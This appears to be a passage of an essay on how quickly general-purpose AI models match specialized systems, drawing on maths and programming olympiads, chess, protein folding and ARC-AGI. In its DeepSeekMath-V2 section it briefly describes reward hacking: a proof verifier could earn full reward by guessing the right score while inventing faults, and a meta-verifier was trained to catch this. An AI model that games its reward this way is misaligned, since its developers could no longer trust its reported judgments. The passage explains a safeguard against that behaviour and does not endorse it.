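Both models worked without tools, meaning that they could only write text and could not use outside programs such as a calculator, a search engine, a Python interpreter or Lean while answering. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI emphasized this, describing the gold-medal model as "a next-word prediction machine" that had produced creative proofs with "no tools no nothing".

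The no-tools condition matters because a tool can solve most of a problem. If a chatbot had AlphaGeometry's symbolic engine, it could produce correct geometry proofs with little geometric ability of its own. In a run without tools, the ability must come from the network and the way people ran it.

"No tools" does not limit how many solutions a model tries in parallel, how much computing it uses within the time allowed, or what it trained on. It can also allow a harness, an ordinary program that sends prompts to a model, collects the answers and selects the next prompt. A harness might have the model write twenty proofs, check each for errors and submit one that passes, but all the mathematics would still come from the model. The condition therefore excludes specialized helper programs but not specialized training, so a developer could truthfully claim "no tools" for a model trained only on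 olympiad proofs.

### Technique, model and release

In July 2025, a claim of generality could be about the technique, the model or the release. A release was general if the public could use the model that earned the score.

| | OpenAI | Google | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| General technique | Claimed it, without details | Described parallel thinking and new reinforcement learning in outline | Neither company's method |
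| General model | Said its model was not specific to the olympiad | Said it had given a general model extra training and materials | The olympiad proofs, but not the same weights on other tasks |
| General release | Planned nothing with this level of mathematical ability for several months | Promised access for trusted testers, then for subscribers | Google's testers could try a version; OpenAI offered no access |

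Google's release was of limited use as a check because the Deep Think mode that subscribers received in August was a faster version, which Google rated at bronze level on the 2025 problems. Burnham gave it a problem that AlphaProof had failed to solve, and it was wrong in all six attempts. Subscribers could confirm that this version was general, because it would answer questions on any subject, but they could not confirm that it was the version with the gold-medal score.

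The published proofs were good evidence of mathematical ability, but they could not show whether the same weights could also summarize a contract or hold a conversation. A network trained only on mathematics could have produced equally good proofs. OpenAI's proofs were in an odd, clipped style, which Wei attributed to the model being "very much an experimental model".

### An unusually easy Problem 3

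Burnham returned to his forecasts in August, in Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025). He used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American olympiad team. Chen rated Problems 1 to 5, which the models had solved, at 5, 20, 25, 15 and 15, and Problem 6 at 50. Most olympiads have two easy, two medium and two hard problems, but Problem 6 was the only hard one that year. Only two other olympiad problems since 2000 had been as hard.

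In 2024 AlphaProof had solved a problem rated 40 for difficulty, and Google had announced in May that Deep Think had solved a USAMO problem rated 30. The new models had no chance to show progress, because the problems they solved were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, and the remaining one was far harder. Burnham concluded that nobody could tell whether language models had even caught up with AlphaProof.

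Problem 3 is a good example of a problem that yields to obvious steps. It concerns functions *f* that turn positive integers into positive integers, with the property that f(a) divides

bᵃ − f(b)^f(a)

for all positive integers *a* and *b*. Contestants had to find how large f(n) can be compared with *n*. Since the property holds for every *a* and *b*, a solver can learn a great deal by plugging in numbers. Setting both equal to *n* shows that f(n) divides nⁿ. Prime numbers then show that either f(n) = n for every *n*, or f(r) = 1 for every odd prime *r*. In the second case, OpenAI's model argued that no odd prime can divide any value of the function:

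1. Suppose an odd prime *r* divides f(n), and set a = n and b = r.
2. Then f(n) divides rⁿ − f(r)^f(n), which equals rⁿ − 1 because f(r) = 1.
3. Since *r* divides f(n), it must also divide rⁿ − 1.
4. But *r* divides rⁿ, so it would have to divide 1, which is impossible.

Every value is therefore a power of 2, and further substitutions show that f(n) is at most 4n. Both companies' models used essentially the same approach as Chen's solution.

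Burnham used a solution to Problem 3 or 6 as a sign of new ability, because those problems are normally hard. In 2025, a solution to Problem 3 met that criterion but did not reflect new ability. Paul Christiano's rule for picking the hardest problem in advance worked better. It selected Problem 6 because that was a combinatorics problem, and neither model solved it.

In Problem 6, contestants had to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles needed to cover all but one square in each row and column of a 2,025 by 2,025 grid. The answer is much smaller than the obvious guess of 4,048. Epoch AI found that no language model reached the right number, let alone a proof. According to Willison, only 6 of the 630 students earned full marks on the problem.

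Problem 1, the easiest for people, was harder for the models. It concerns sets of lines that cover a triangular array of points. A person can see that, in all but the smallest case, one line must run along a side of the triangle. Removing that side leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind, and repeating the step reduces the problem to three lines. Chen's solution makes this reduction in one sentence, while both models needed paragraphs of algebra. Burnham thought they lacked spatial intuition and used extra thinking time to compensate. A general model's abilities can be uneven even within one school exam.

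He did call the models reliable. Each company submitted one solution per problem, and none of the five contained a logical gap, although no program had checked them. This is stronger evidence for Brown's claim about hard-to-verify tasks than the difficulty of the problems is.

### The models that people could use in July 2025

*MathArena* (2025), a project that tests language models on contests too recent to have appeared in their training data, gave the same six problems to publicly available models. For each attempt, the model wrote 32 solutions and chose one by comparing them in a knockout tournament. The best of the models released before the contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro, earned 31.6% of the points, or about 13 out of 42. xAI's Grok 4 earned 21.4%, or 9 points. Both scores were below the 19 points needed for a bronze medal.

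The gap between 13 and 35 could mean that the companies' experimental models were quite different from their products, or that the products needed a better harness. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* describes a harness that prompts a model to write a proof, look for mistakes in it and repair them. With this harness and no change to their weights, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5 each solved five of the six problems. GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August, had scored 38.1% without the harness.

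This result is weaker than an official one because it came after the solutions were public. Burnham mentioned what appears to be an early version of the result, for Gemini alone, and pointed out that nobody had registered the method in advance or verified the result independently. If the result holds up, models that anyone could use in July 2025 already had most of the mathematics needed for gold but lacked a way to catch their own errors. That would be some evidence, but not proof, that OpenAI reached gold without special training for the olympiad.

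The harness also matters for any criterion about public models. Whether the rule "a publicly available general-purpose model must earn gold" is met depends on whether people may write a program that sends the model back to correct its work or must accept its first answer.

### Formal provers at the same contest

Two companies attempted the 2025 problems with systems closer to AlphaProof. Harmonic, an American start-up, built Aristotle, which searches for proofs in Lean using a language model to suggest intermediate steps. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, used Seed-Prover, a language model trained to write Lean proofs and revise them when Lean reports an error. Like AlphaProof, both systems relied on a separate program for geometry.

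Harmonic reported proofs of Problems 1 to 5. ByteDance first reported 30 points, a silver-medal score, and completed a fifth problem later. Lean checked these proofs, except for the parts that the geometry programs supplied. Neither company's system solved Problem 6.

Two specialized systems and two language models solved the same five problems and left the same one unsolved, so no one could tell from the list of solved problems alone which systems were general. Burnham thought the year's problems were also bad luck for Harmonic, because it could not claim to have solved a new olympiad problem harder than the hardest one AlphaProof had solved.

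The scores do not reflect the advantage of proofs that a computer can check. The language models, however, wrote proofs that students could read, and the same kind of system could explain them.

### Full marks in 2026

The 2026 olympiad took place in Shanghai, and seven of the 666 contestants earned all 42 points. The *Straits Times* article "AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest" (2026) reported that two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, also claimed full marks. Companies received the problems after the students had finished and had to submit solutions within a time limit. Xiaohongshu said that the rules prohibited human intervention and that the olympiad's organisers graded the solutions.

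Huawei called its system Celia and said that it had shown "comprehensive problem-solving capabilities" across several fields of mathematics. Huawei's phone assistant is also called Celia, but the shared name is not evidence that the phones run the system that solved the problems. Huawei's statement covers only mathematics, so it does not support claims about other subjects.

Richard Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that dots-note-3.0, a model from the social media company Xiaohongshu (known in English as RedNote), was still in a test phase and that the company promised to release it openly soon. In August the company's laboratory, dots studio, published the weights of a model called dots3-note Preview. Dots studio's *dots3-note-prev* lists mathematics, general knowledge, programming, and the understanding of documents, images,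 audio and video among the model's uses.

According to van Weelie (2026), in *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview*, however, dots studio won the medal with a branch of the published model, meaning a separate version developed from it. The studio built an internal harness around this branch to generate proofs recursively and use tools to evaluate and improve them. The perfect score therefore belongs to a close relative of a general model, combined with a purpose-built program and tools. Users of the published weights cannot reproduce the exam result without the branch and the harness.

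Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the questions to four other models: one from OpenAI, one from Anthropic, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and one from the start-up Axiom Math. He reported that each scored 42 points. The Romanian newspaper Jurnalul (2026) reported that agents based on Anthropic's Claude had graded the answers, and complained that much of the press had treated the results as equal to the official ones.

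Axiom's system, unlike the others, is specialized. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) explains that AxiomProver takes a problem in ordinary language, translates it into Lean and proves it there. AlphaProof had needed people to translate the problems for the 2024 olympiad. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) reports that the system also solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam contest, 8 of them within the exam time. Specialized and general systems reached the same score at the 2026 olympiad, as they had in 2025, but this time it was the maximum, so it cannot show which of them is better.

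Two further tests used general-purpose models that outsiders can try.

| System | Points out of 42 | How people ran it | Graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celia | 42 | Huawei's submission to the organisers | Olympiad organisers |
| dots-note-3.0 | 42 | A branch of the model in a harness with tools | Olympiad organisers |
| AxiomProver | 42 | Das's private test | Claude-based agents |
| Kimi K3 | 42 | Das's private test | Claude-based agents |
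| Kimi K3 | 35 | Cline's test, best score on each problem | Language models |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 | Cline's test, best score on each problem | Language models |
| Claude Fable 5 | 41 | Cline's test, best score on each problem | Language models |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 30 | Cline's test, best score on each problem | Language models |
| Claude Opus 5 | 42 | Anthropic's test, without tools or a harness | Language models, then human experts |

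Cline, which makes an AI programming tool, tested eight models in *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* (2026). Each model received the problem and an instruction to submit its strongest complete solution, and its only tool was for submitting that solution. Cline ran every model several times and kept its best score on each problem, so a model's total may combine scores from different attempts. Students get one attempt, and the 2025 models from OpenAI and Google were judged on one submission per problem.

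Kimi K3 scored seven points lower in Cline's test than in Das's, losing three points on Problem 2 and four on Problem 6. The difference could be due to different harnesses, luck, or a more lenient grader in Das's test. Cline warns that small changes in prompts or repeated attempts can shift the scores. GPT-5.6 Sol's perfect score is better supported, because Cline reports that other groups reproduced it with different settings.

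DeepSeek V4 Flash attracted attention because its best run cost 12 cents. It scored 30 points, one more than gold required, but had complete proofs for only three problems. The other nine points were partial credit, which human olympiad graders give sparingly, and a slightly stricter grader would have left it with silver. Cline also wrote that it had used the model directly and that the model had no special training for olympiad problems. Direct use shows that Cline added no such training, but not whether DeepSeek had done so earlier.

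### What outsiders can check on a released model

The clearest result for a single general-purpose model comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published eight days after the exam ended. Anthropic gave the model each problem without tools or a harness and asked for a rigorous proof, with a limit of 256,000 tokens for the reasoning and proof together. The model wrote four solutions to each problem. Three language models judged all 24 correct, and human experts gave full marks to the six that Anthropic had chosen in advance for them to grade.

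One solution came from a second attempt at a lower effort setting, after the model used up its allowance on the first. Otherwise the conditions were stricter than in most of the other tests, with no program to send a faulty proof back for repair and no selection of the best answer. Anthropic ran the test, and two of the three judging models were its own, so the human grades are stronger evidence than the panel's.

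The same document reports the model's results in programming, web search, medicine, law and biology. Unless otherwise noted, Anthropic ran these tests on the final, released version of the model. Opus 5 solved 79.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a set of real software problems, and scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, a later version of François Chollet's puzzle test. One trained model therefore did the olympiad and many other tasks, although it was much better at some than at others.

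In 2025, the evidence for such breadth was what OpenAI and Google said about models that almost nobody else could use. Now anyone with access to a released model can test this by asking it for both an olympiad proof and a letter to a landlord. Cline's best runs cost only about $3 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $17 with Claude Fable 5. Outsiders can also choose new problems, which guards against a company reporting only its successes.

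Outsiders cannot tell from a released model how its developer trained it. Anthropic describes Opus 5's training data broadly as a mix of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data generated by other models. The private datasets could contain any number of olympiad proofs. They could not have contained the 2026 problems if the stated cut-off of May 2026 is right, because the exam took place in July. But outsiders cannot directly verify that date or measure how much the model trained on similar problems.

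How much special preparation for the olympiad matters depends on the criterion. A model that has practiced heavily on olympiad problems is still general-purpose if it can do many unrelated tasks without retraining. The released models of 2026 meet a criterion that considers only what one model can do. If the criterion also forbids special preparation, it is unclear whether they meet it, and Google's 2025 model would fail by Google's own account.

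The 2026 results are also more informative about ability than those of 2025. According to Cline, the typical contestant in 2026 scored zero on Problem 3 and on Problem 6, so full marks required solving two problems that most students could not. Someone still has to read the proofs to answer Burnham's question about creativity.

The date of the milestone remains uncertain. If a company's word is enough to resolve a forecasting question, a general-purpose model reached olympiad gold in July 2025. If outsiders must have access to the same model, without a special harness, the first secure date is a year later. The 2026 successes make OpenAI's account of its unreleased 2025 model more believable, because they show that a general-purpose model can do even better on this exam, but they don't show what that earlier model could do at the time.

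## Do general models catch up with specialized systems?

Google's specialized systems reached silver at the mathematics olympiad in 2024, and general-purpose models reached gold a year later. If general models usually follow specialized ones after a short delay, a forecaster can treat a specialized system's success as a sign that a general model will soon do the same. Programming contests are the best place to check this because OpenAI tried both kinds of system on the same problems.

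### Two OpenAI systems on one exam

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a programming contest for school students. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes its rules. Over two days, contestants attempt six problems worth up to 100 points each, and about one in twelve contestants wins gold. They may submit up to 50 programs per problem. A computer runs each program on hidden tests and gives partial credit for subtasks, which are versions of the problem with different limits on the input.

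Before the 2024 contest, OpenAI took o1, its first reasoning model, and gave it more reinforcement learning on programming tasks. The result was o1-ioi, which El-Kishky (2024), in *OpenAI's o1 Competing on IOI*, called "a specialized variant fine-tuned for competitive programming". El-Kishky and his colleagues describe the procedure they built around it in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025):

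1. They split each problem into its subtasks and gave the model a separate document for each.
2. The model wrote 10,000 programs for every subtask.
3. It also wrote test inputs. Programs that produced the same outputs on those inputs went into one group.
4. A scoring formula ranked the groups, and the system submitted up to 50 programs per problem, taking the subtasks in turn.

The system competed live and scored 213 points, placing it in the 49th percentile. El-Kishky and colleagues estimated that 50 randomly chosen submissions would have scored 156, so the selection procedure added about 57 points. With 10,000 submissions allowed per problem, the system scored 362.14, enough for a gold medal.

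They later gave the same six problems to an early version of o3, OpenAI's next general reasoning model. It received each problem whole, without the subtask documents or the grouping, and scored 395.64 with the normal limit of 50 submissions. During training, o3 had learned to write a slow but simple program and compare its answers with those of the fast program it was going to submit. This check replaced part of the old procedure.

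On Codeforces, a website that rates programmers much as chess federations rate players, the paper separates the effects of training and procedure.

| System | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 |
| o1-ioi, with contest training only | 1807 |
| o1-ioi, with the full procedure | 2214 |
| o3 | 2724 |

Under the usual formula for such ratings, a player who is 510 points ahead should finish higher with probability

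1 / (1 + 10^(−510/400)) ≈ 0.95

so o3 would beat the specialized system about 19 times in 20. Specialization still helped a great deal. It added 541 points to o1, three quarters of them from the procedure rather than the training. But o3 was 1,051 points above o1.

In this comparison, a later general model beat an earlier specialized one, but the comparison is not fully controlled, because o3 also had more reinforcement learning and newer training data. o3 might have scored even higher with its own contest training and procedure, but OpenAI has published no such test.

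Saengja, a former IOI medallist, argued in *o1-ioi and o3 in competitive programming* that o1-ioi's score with 10,000 submissions had foreshadowed o3's. The argument is a good one, because o1-ioi, the specialized system, could already write programs worth a gold medal but could not pick them out. A few months later o3, a general model, reached a gold-medal score with 50 submissions.

### The result that resolved Metaculus's question

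In September 2022, Metaculus user qumeric (2022) asked when an AI would first win IOI gold, in *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad*. The question resolved to 3 February 2025. No contest took place that month, but *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* appeared then. A trader on Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on the IOI*, which followed Metaculus's resolution, linked to the paper and wrote that o3 had achieved gold on the 2024 problems and that the Metaculus question had resolved. Metaculus therefore almost certainly based its resolution on o3's score of 395.64.

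Manifold's version of the rules allowed the AI unlimited computing power and the same time as a contestant, but no internet and no earlier access to the problems. The rules did not mention generality, so a specialized system would have counted, and o1-ioi failed to qualify only because of the 50-submission limit. On a Manifold market with an earlier deadline, one trader asked whether a gold won by a certain method would be valid, and another pointed to that limit.

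The ruling on o3 was fairly generous. The rules said that an entry should not use data uploaded after the latest competition, but OpenAI ran the model after the contest, when the problems were public. Outsiders had to trust that OpenAI had not trained o3 on them.

Forecasters had expected a longer wait. On 21 December 2024, the median forecast on Metaculus was 25 February 2026, and the middle half of the forecast ran from March 2025 to October 2027. The actual date was earlier than that entire range. A specialized system's near miss was already public by then, and OpenAI had announced o3 the day before, so the 40 forecasters had probably not yet taken the news into account.

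### The 2025 contests and the return of specialization

OpenAI entered the 2025 IOI with several general-purpose reasoning models, including the one behind its mathematics gold. It placed sixth against 330 students, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad* (2025). The company said it had not trained any of the models specifically for the contest. It used another model and a simple rule to choose among the answers, instead of the 2024 procedure.

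At the 2025 finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), OpenAI's entry solved all 12 problems, one more than the best human team. The contest is for university teams of three, who have five hours and get no partial credit. OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad, quoted by Willison, said the company had not trained any model specifically for the ICPC and had used "no bespoke test-time harness whatsoever". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*, GPT-5 found 11 of the solutions, and an experimental model chose which solutions to submit and solved the last problem on its ninth try. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had solved 10 problems, which would have placed it second among the teams.

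As with the mathematics olympiad, "no training for the ICPC" does not rule out training on similar problems. But GPT-5 was sold to the public, so it was clearly a general model. *LiveOIBench*, an independent test, tried 34 models on recent informatics olympiad problems. GPT-5 did best and on average beat most contestants, though not the top medallists.

*Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) returned to a purpose-built procedure, using it with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight general model. Ficek and colleagues later found that the model earns 244 points, about 41% of the total, on the 2025 IOI problems in single attempts. The procedure reached the gold threshold of 438.3 points by generating many programs, grouping them by behaviour and submitting the most promising.

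Ficek and colleagues at NVIDIA then specialized the weights too, by fine-tuning two models on a stronger model's solutions to contest problems. On the 2025 IOI, fine-tuning raised the small model's score for a single attempt from 130 to 280, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 291. Fine-tuning raised the large model's score only from 273 to 304. Contest training seems to add less to a general model that is already more capable, although the large model also had less of it.

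Ficek and colleagues prepared a version of the large model for the 2026 IOI alone. Running on up to 760 NVIDIA processors, it scored 535.4 out of 600. Xu Qiwen of China, whom Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026) names as the winner, scored 498.27. Ficek and colleagues believe this is the first time an AI has outscored the best human on any IOI. The run was unofficial, and the organisers did not supervise it. Five later runs with the standard procedure averaged 521.72, and one scored higher than the live run, so the last-minute adaptations may have made little difference.

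A specialized model thus set the record about 18 months after a general one had overtaken o1-ioi. But it had learned from solutions by GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that was not built for the contest. In single attempts on the 2025 problems, GLM-5.2 scored 66.0% and the specialized model 59.4%. Developers can specialize the newest general model and get ahead again for a while, so general models may never catch up for good.

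In July 2026 an OpenAI system beat all 12 finalists in both divisions of the AtCoder World Tour Finals, a contest in Japan for the world's best programmers. A year earlier, OpenAI had come second in the division for open-ended problems, but its models had not been good enough for the division that requires exact solutions, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that the 2026 system was a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small harness. It scored 8,300 points on the exact problems, while the runner-up scored 4,300.

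### Chess

General models have had much less success at chess, which Deep Blue mastered in 1997. In August 2025, the data-science platform Kaggle held a chess tournament for eight general-purpose models, which had to play without a chess engine. OpenAI's o3 won, beating Grok 4 by four games to none in the final. Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, estimated o3's rating at about 1200 and Grok 4's at about 800. Club players often reach 1500, Carlsen is above 2800, and the best engines are rated far higher than he is. Some models lost games because they kept trying illegal moves.

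Chess skill has not risen steadily with general ability. In 2023 the computer scientist Mathieu Acher estimated that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, an older OpenAI model that continues a text, played at a rating of about 1750 when he gave it the moves of a game so far. Carlsen's estimate for o3 was much lower, although o3 was far better at mathematics and programming.

The type of network does not seem to be the obstacle. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a transformer with 270 million weights on 10 million games in which the engine Stockfish had evaluated the moves. The model reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people without looking ahead, but it could only play chess.

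### Protein structures

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and working out that shape in a laboratory can take months or years. In November 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won CASP, a contest in which entrants predict shapes that laboratories have found but not yet published. Its median score was 92.4 out of 100, and the organisers regard a score of about 90 as comparable to laboratory results.

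AlphaFold 2 first looks up similar protein chains in other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together during evolution, they are probably close in the folded protein. The network combines many such clues into estimates of how every pair of positions relates, then turns these into coordinates. It learned from roughly 170,000 known structures.

AlphaFold 2's best-known rival, Meta's ESMFold, uses a language model trained on protein sequences instead of human text, so it is just as specialized. Ille and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4, a general-purpose model, and found that it could write plausible coordinates for single amino acids and for a short spiral, one of the simplest shapes in proteins. No general-purpose model is known to have matched AlphaFold 2 using only its own weights. A scientist's AI assistant can run AlphaFold, but the specialized system then makes the prediction.

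### ARC-AGI

François Chollet's visual puzzles are meant to resist specialization, yet specialized systems led for years on the original set, now called ARC-AGI-1. The two best teams in a public contest that ended in November 2024 solved 55.5% and 53.5% of the hidden puzzles. They used models fine-tuned for the puzzles and trained them further on each puzzle's examples. General-purpose products could not take part because entries had to run on limited hardware without internet access.

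A month later, a preview of o3 scored 75.7% on a similar hidden set. The preview had trained on some of the public puzzles, so its score was not a clean result for a general model. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*, the version OpenAI later released did worse than the preview. It solved 53% in April 2025.

Small specialized networks then did well again. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's *Less is More* (2025) presented the Tiny Recursive Model, which has only 7 million weights. The model keeps a draft answer and working notes, revises the notes several times, uses them to improve the draft, and repeats the cycle. She reported that it scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, compared with 37% and 5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, though Grok 4 scored higher on both. The network must train on a puzzle's examples before it can answer, and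 it cannot do other kinds of tasks.

The Tiny Recursive Model's lead over general models like Gemini 2.5 Pro did not last. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI-1 test, measured the Tiny Recursive Model at 40%, at a cost of $1.76 a puzzle. By 2026, the foundation had verified general models at 97.5% (Claude Opus 5) and 98% (Gemini 3.1 Pro). Gemini 3.1 Pro also cost less, at $0.52 a puzzle.

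### The gaps side by side

The table adds two cases told earlier, the WinoGrande pronoun test and the mathematics olympiad.

| Task | First specialized success | First general success | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beating the world chess champion | Deep Blue, May 1997 | None by August 2025 | Over 28 years |
| Protein structures close to experimental accuracy | AlphaFold 2, November 2020 | None known | Almost 6 years so far |
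| 90% on WinoGrande | UNICORN, by 2021 | PaLM 2, May 2023 | About 2 years |
| Silver or better at the IMO | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, July 2024 | OpenAI and Google, July 2025 | 1 year |
| Gold score on the 2024 IOI, any number of submissions | o1-ioi, September 2024 | o3, February 2025 | 5 months |
| Half of the hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles | Contest teams, November 2024 | Released o3, April 2025 | 5 months |

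Small changes to a criterion alter these gaps. Under the 50-submission limit, o3 was the first system of either kind to reach an IOI gold score, so there was no gap. If the preview of o3 counts as general, the gap for ARC-AGI-1 shrinks to one month.

### Checking, data and effort

Having answers that are easy to check may help a general model catch up, but it is not enough. It may explain the short gaps in mathematics and programming, where developers can use in general training the same kinds of test that made o1-ioi and AlphaProof possible. But chess is even easier to check, since a program can immediately check whether a move is legal and who has won, and general models were still playing like casual amateurs in 2025.

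The amount of training data is no better an explanation. People have recorded billions of online chess games, and OpenAI included games by fairly strong players in GPT-4's training. There are also more known protein structures than the 22,000 problems in Ficek and colleagues' collection. The form of the data probably matters more than the amount. A contest problem is a page of prose, so a model can use what it has learned from other sources about reading, calculating and programming. Very little of what a model learns from text helps with a table of atomic coordinates.

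Developers' effort fits the pattern best. Companies sell programming assistants and advertise mathematics results, so they put a great deal of effort into both. ARC-AGI had prize money, and laboratories quote their scores on it when they release a model. A chatbot that plays grandmaster chess would bring in little revenue, because Stockfish is free. AlphaFold is also free for most scientists. A successful specialized system can therefore delay general models from catching up by removing the reason to try. *Montezuma's Revenge* is in a similar position, since nobody seems to be training general models to play it.

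The explanation that nobody tried is easy to abuse, because anyone can apply it to any missing result. It is useful for forecasting only if there is separate evidence of effort, such as prizes, products or published attempts. There is some such evidence for chess, because DeepMind's transformer shows that a developer who wanted a strong chess-playing network could train one. It does not show whether the same weights could also remain a good chatbot. There is less evidence for proteins, and the task may be a bad fit for a model trained mostly on text.

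### How far a forecaster can rely on the gaps

These six cases are not a random sample. People write about a task when both kinds of system have done it, or when the contrast is as striking as in chess. There is no list of the factory robots, fraud detectors and weather models that nobody has tried to replace with a general model. The sample also leaves out tasks that a general model did first, such as the SAT and the short Turing test, because they have no gap to measure.

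The four completed gaps average just under a year, but that average leaves out the tasks where general models have not yet caught up. Including the gaps for those tasks, chess and proteins, at their current lengths raises the average to more than six years, and it will keep rising until general models catch up. The median is more reliable because it does not depend on how long the two open gaps eventually become. It is about 18 months, halfway between the gaps for the mathematics olympiad and WinoGrande. With only six cases, one more could still change it considerably.

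The chess gap also began long before any general-purpose model existed. If counted from Gato in 2022, it would be about three years long as of August 2025 instead of 28. Chess has the highest standard in the table, since a machine had to beat the best player alive, while the olympiad rows require the level of a very good student.

A forecaster can reasonably rely on the short gaps when a new specialized success resembles those cases, in that the problem comes in words or code, a program or a grader can check the answer, and AI companies want the ability for their products. A general success within two years is then more likely than not. For a game, a laboratory measurement or a robot's task, the specialized result is almost no help in predicting when a general one will come, and it would be more useful to find out who is working on it.

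## Where does the line between general and specialized blur?

Measuring how long general models take to catch up requires deciding which systems are general, and some are hard to classify. For example, the preview of o3 that did well on ARC-AGI-1 was a general model that had also trained on some of the puzzles. Developers combine general and specialized parts in at least five ways. For each, it helps to ask where the skill is, who put it there and whether the system could handle a different task. Metaculus's definition of "unified" requires one system applicable to many problems and excludes a set of sub-systems specialized to particular tasks. This definition works better for some combinations than for others.

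### A general model trained to write proofs

In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek presented DeepSeekMath-V2, a language model that writes mathematical proofs in ordinary language and looks for mistakes in them. DeepSeek built it from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp-Base, a general-purpose model. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, explain why the usual reward for correct final answers was not enough. A model can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning, and many proof problems have no final answer to check. AlphaProof avoided this difficulty by writing its proofs in Lean. Shao and colleagues trained a language model to do the checking instead:

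1. They collected 17,503 contest problems that required proofs and had another DeepSeek model attempt them. Mathematicians scored a sample of the attempts: 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors and 0 for one with a fatal flaw.
2. They trained a verifier to list a proof's faults and predict its score. If the true score was *s* and the verifier predicted *s′*, it earned 1 − |s′ − s|.
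3. The verifier could earn the full reward by predicting the right score and inventing the faults. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second checker, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the faults were real, and made the reward depend on its verdict too. Its average rating of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96.
4. They trained a proof generator, which earned more when the verifier gave its proofs higher scores.

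The generator also had to score its own proof. Let *s* now be the verifier's score, *s′* the generator's own score and *m* the meta-verifier's rating of the self-assessment. For an answer in the right format, the reward was

0.76 · s + 0.24 · (1 − |s′ − s|) · m

A correct proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. A worthless proof earns 0.24 if the generator gives it 0 and correctly identifies the faults, but nothing if the generator gives it full marks. This rewards the generator for finding and repairing faults before it answers.

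As the generator improved, its proofs became harder to check. Shao and colleagues ran the verifier several times on each new proof, kept the reported errors that most meta-verification runs confirmed, and trained the next verifier on the results. In the last two rounds, this process replaced human graders entirely.

On the hardest problems, the finished model started with 64 proofs and wrote 64 assessments of each. It then rewrote the best proofs to address the criticisms, for up to 16 rounds or until one passed all 64 checks. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO, enough for 35 points and a gold medal. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best student scored 90. The problems were public by then, and DeepSeek's own experts marked the proofs.

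All of these tests concern proofs, and Shao and colleagues report nothing about the model's conversation, programming or general knowledge. Its mathematical skill came from both general and specialized training and is in a single set of weights, with help from the search procedure. How well it would perform on an unrelated task depends on how much of the original model's ability remained after the specialized training. DeepSeek published the weights, so anyone can test this.

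DeepSeekMath-V2 uses the same network to write and check proofs, so it is clearly not "cobbled together". Shao and colleagues do not give the results needed to judge whether it is "applicable to many problems". The training method may be more general than the model, because it needs no formal language. But it needs experts who can mark work consistently, and consistent marking is harder in many other fields.

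### A general model trained on a specialized system's output

A specialized system can also produce training material for a general one. It solves many problems, and developers add the solutions to the general model's training data. After training, the general model works without the specialized system. Gato, for example, was trained on recordings of specialist agents.

Something similar may have happened with the mathematics olympiad. Before the 2025 contest, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI thought it plausible that Gemini's Deep Think mode had trained partly on data from AlphaProof. If it did, either somebody translated the proofs or the model transferred what it learned from Lean to ordinary language, because AlphaProof writes only Lean and Deep Think wrote its olympiad proofs in ordinary language.

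If Burnham was right, AlphaProof helped Google's general model win gold a year after AlphaProof's own silver. A forecaster could then expect short gaps between specialized and general success where a company owns both kinds of system and uses the specialized one to train the general one, but not where the specialized system's output is secret or useless as training text.

Metaculus's definition allows a model trained in this way because it concerns the parts of the finished system, not the source of the training data, and the skill is now in the general model's own weights. The model can still attempt new tasks as well as it could before. But the skill it learned from the specialized system may extend little beyond what that system practised, so a very different task could require another specialized system first.

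The borrowing also works in the other direction, as when NVIDIA's specialized programming model learned from GLM-5.2.

### A general model with a chess engine or a proof checker

Most companies now let their models use outside programs. The developer gives the model a description of each program. To use a program, the model writes a request in a fixed format. Ordinary software then runs the program and adds the result to the text the model reads next.

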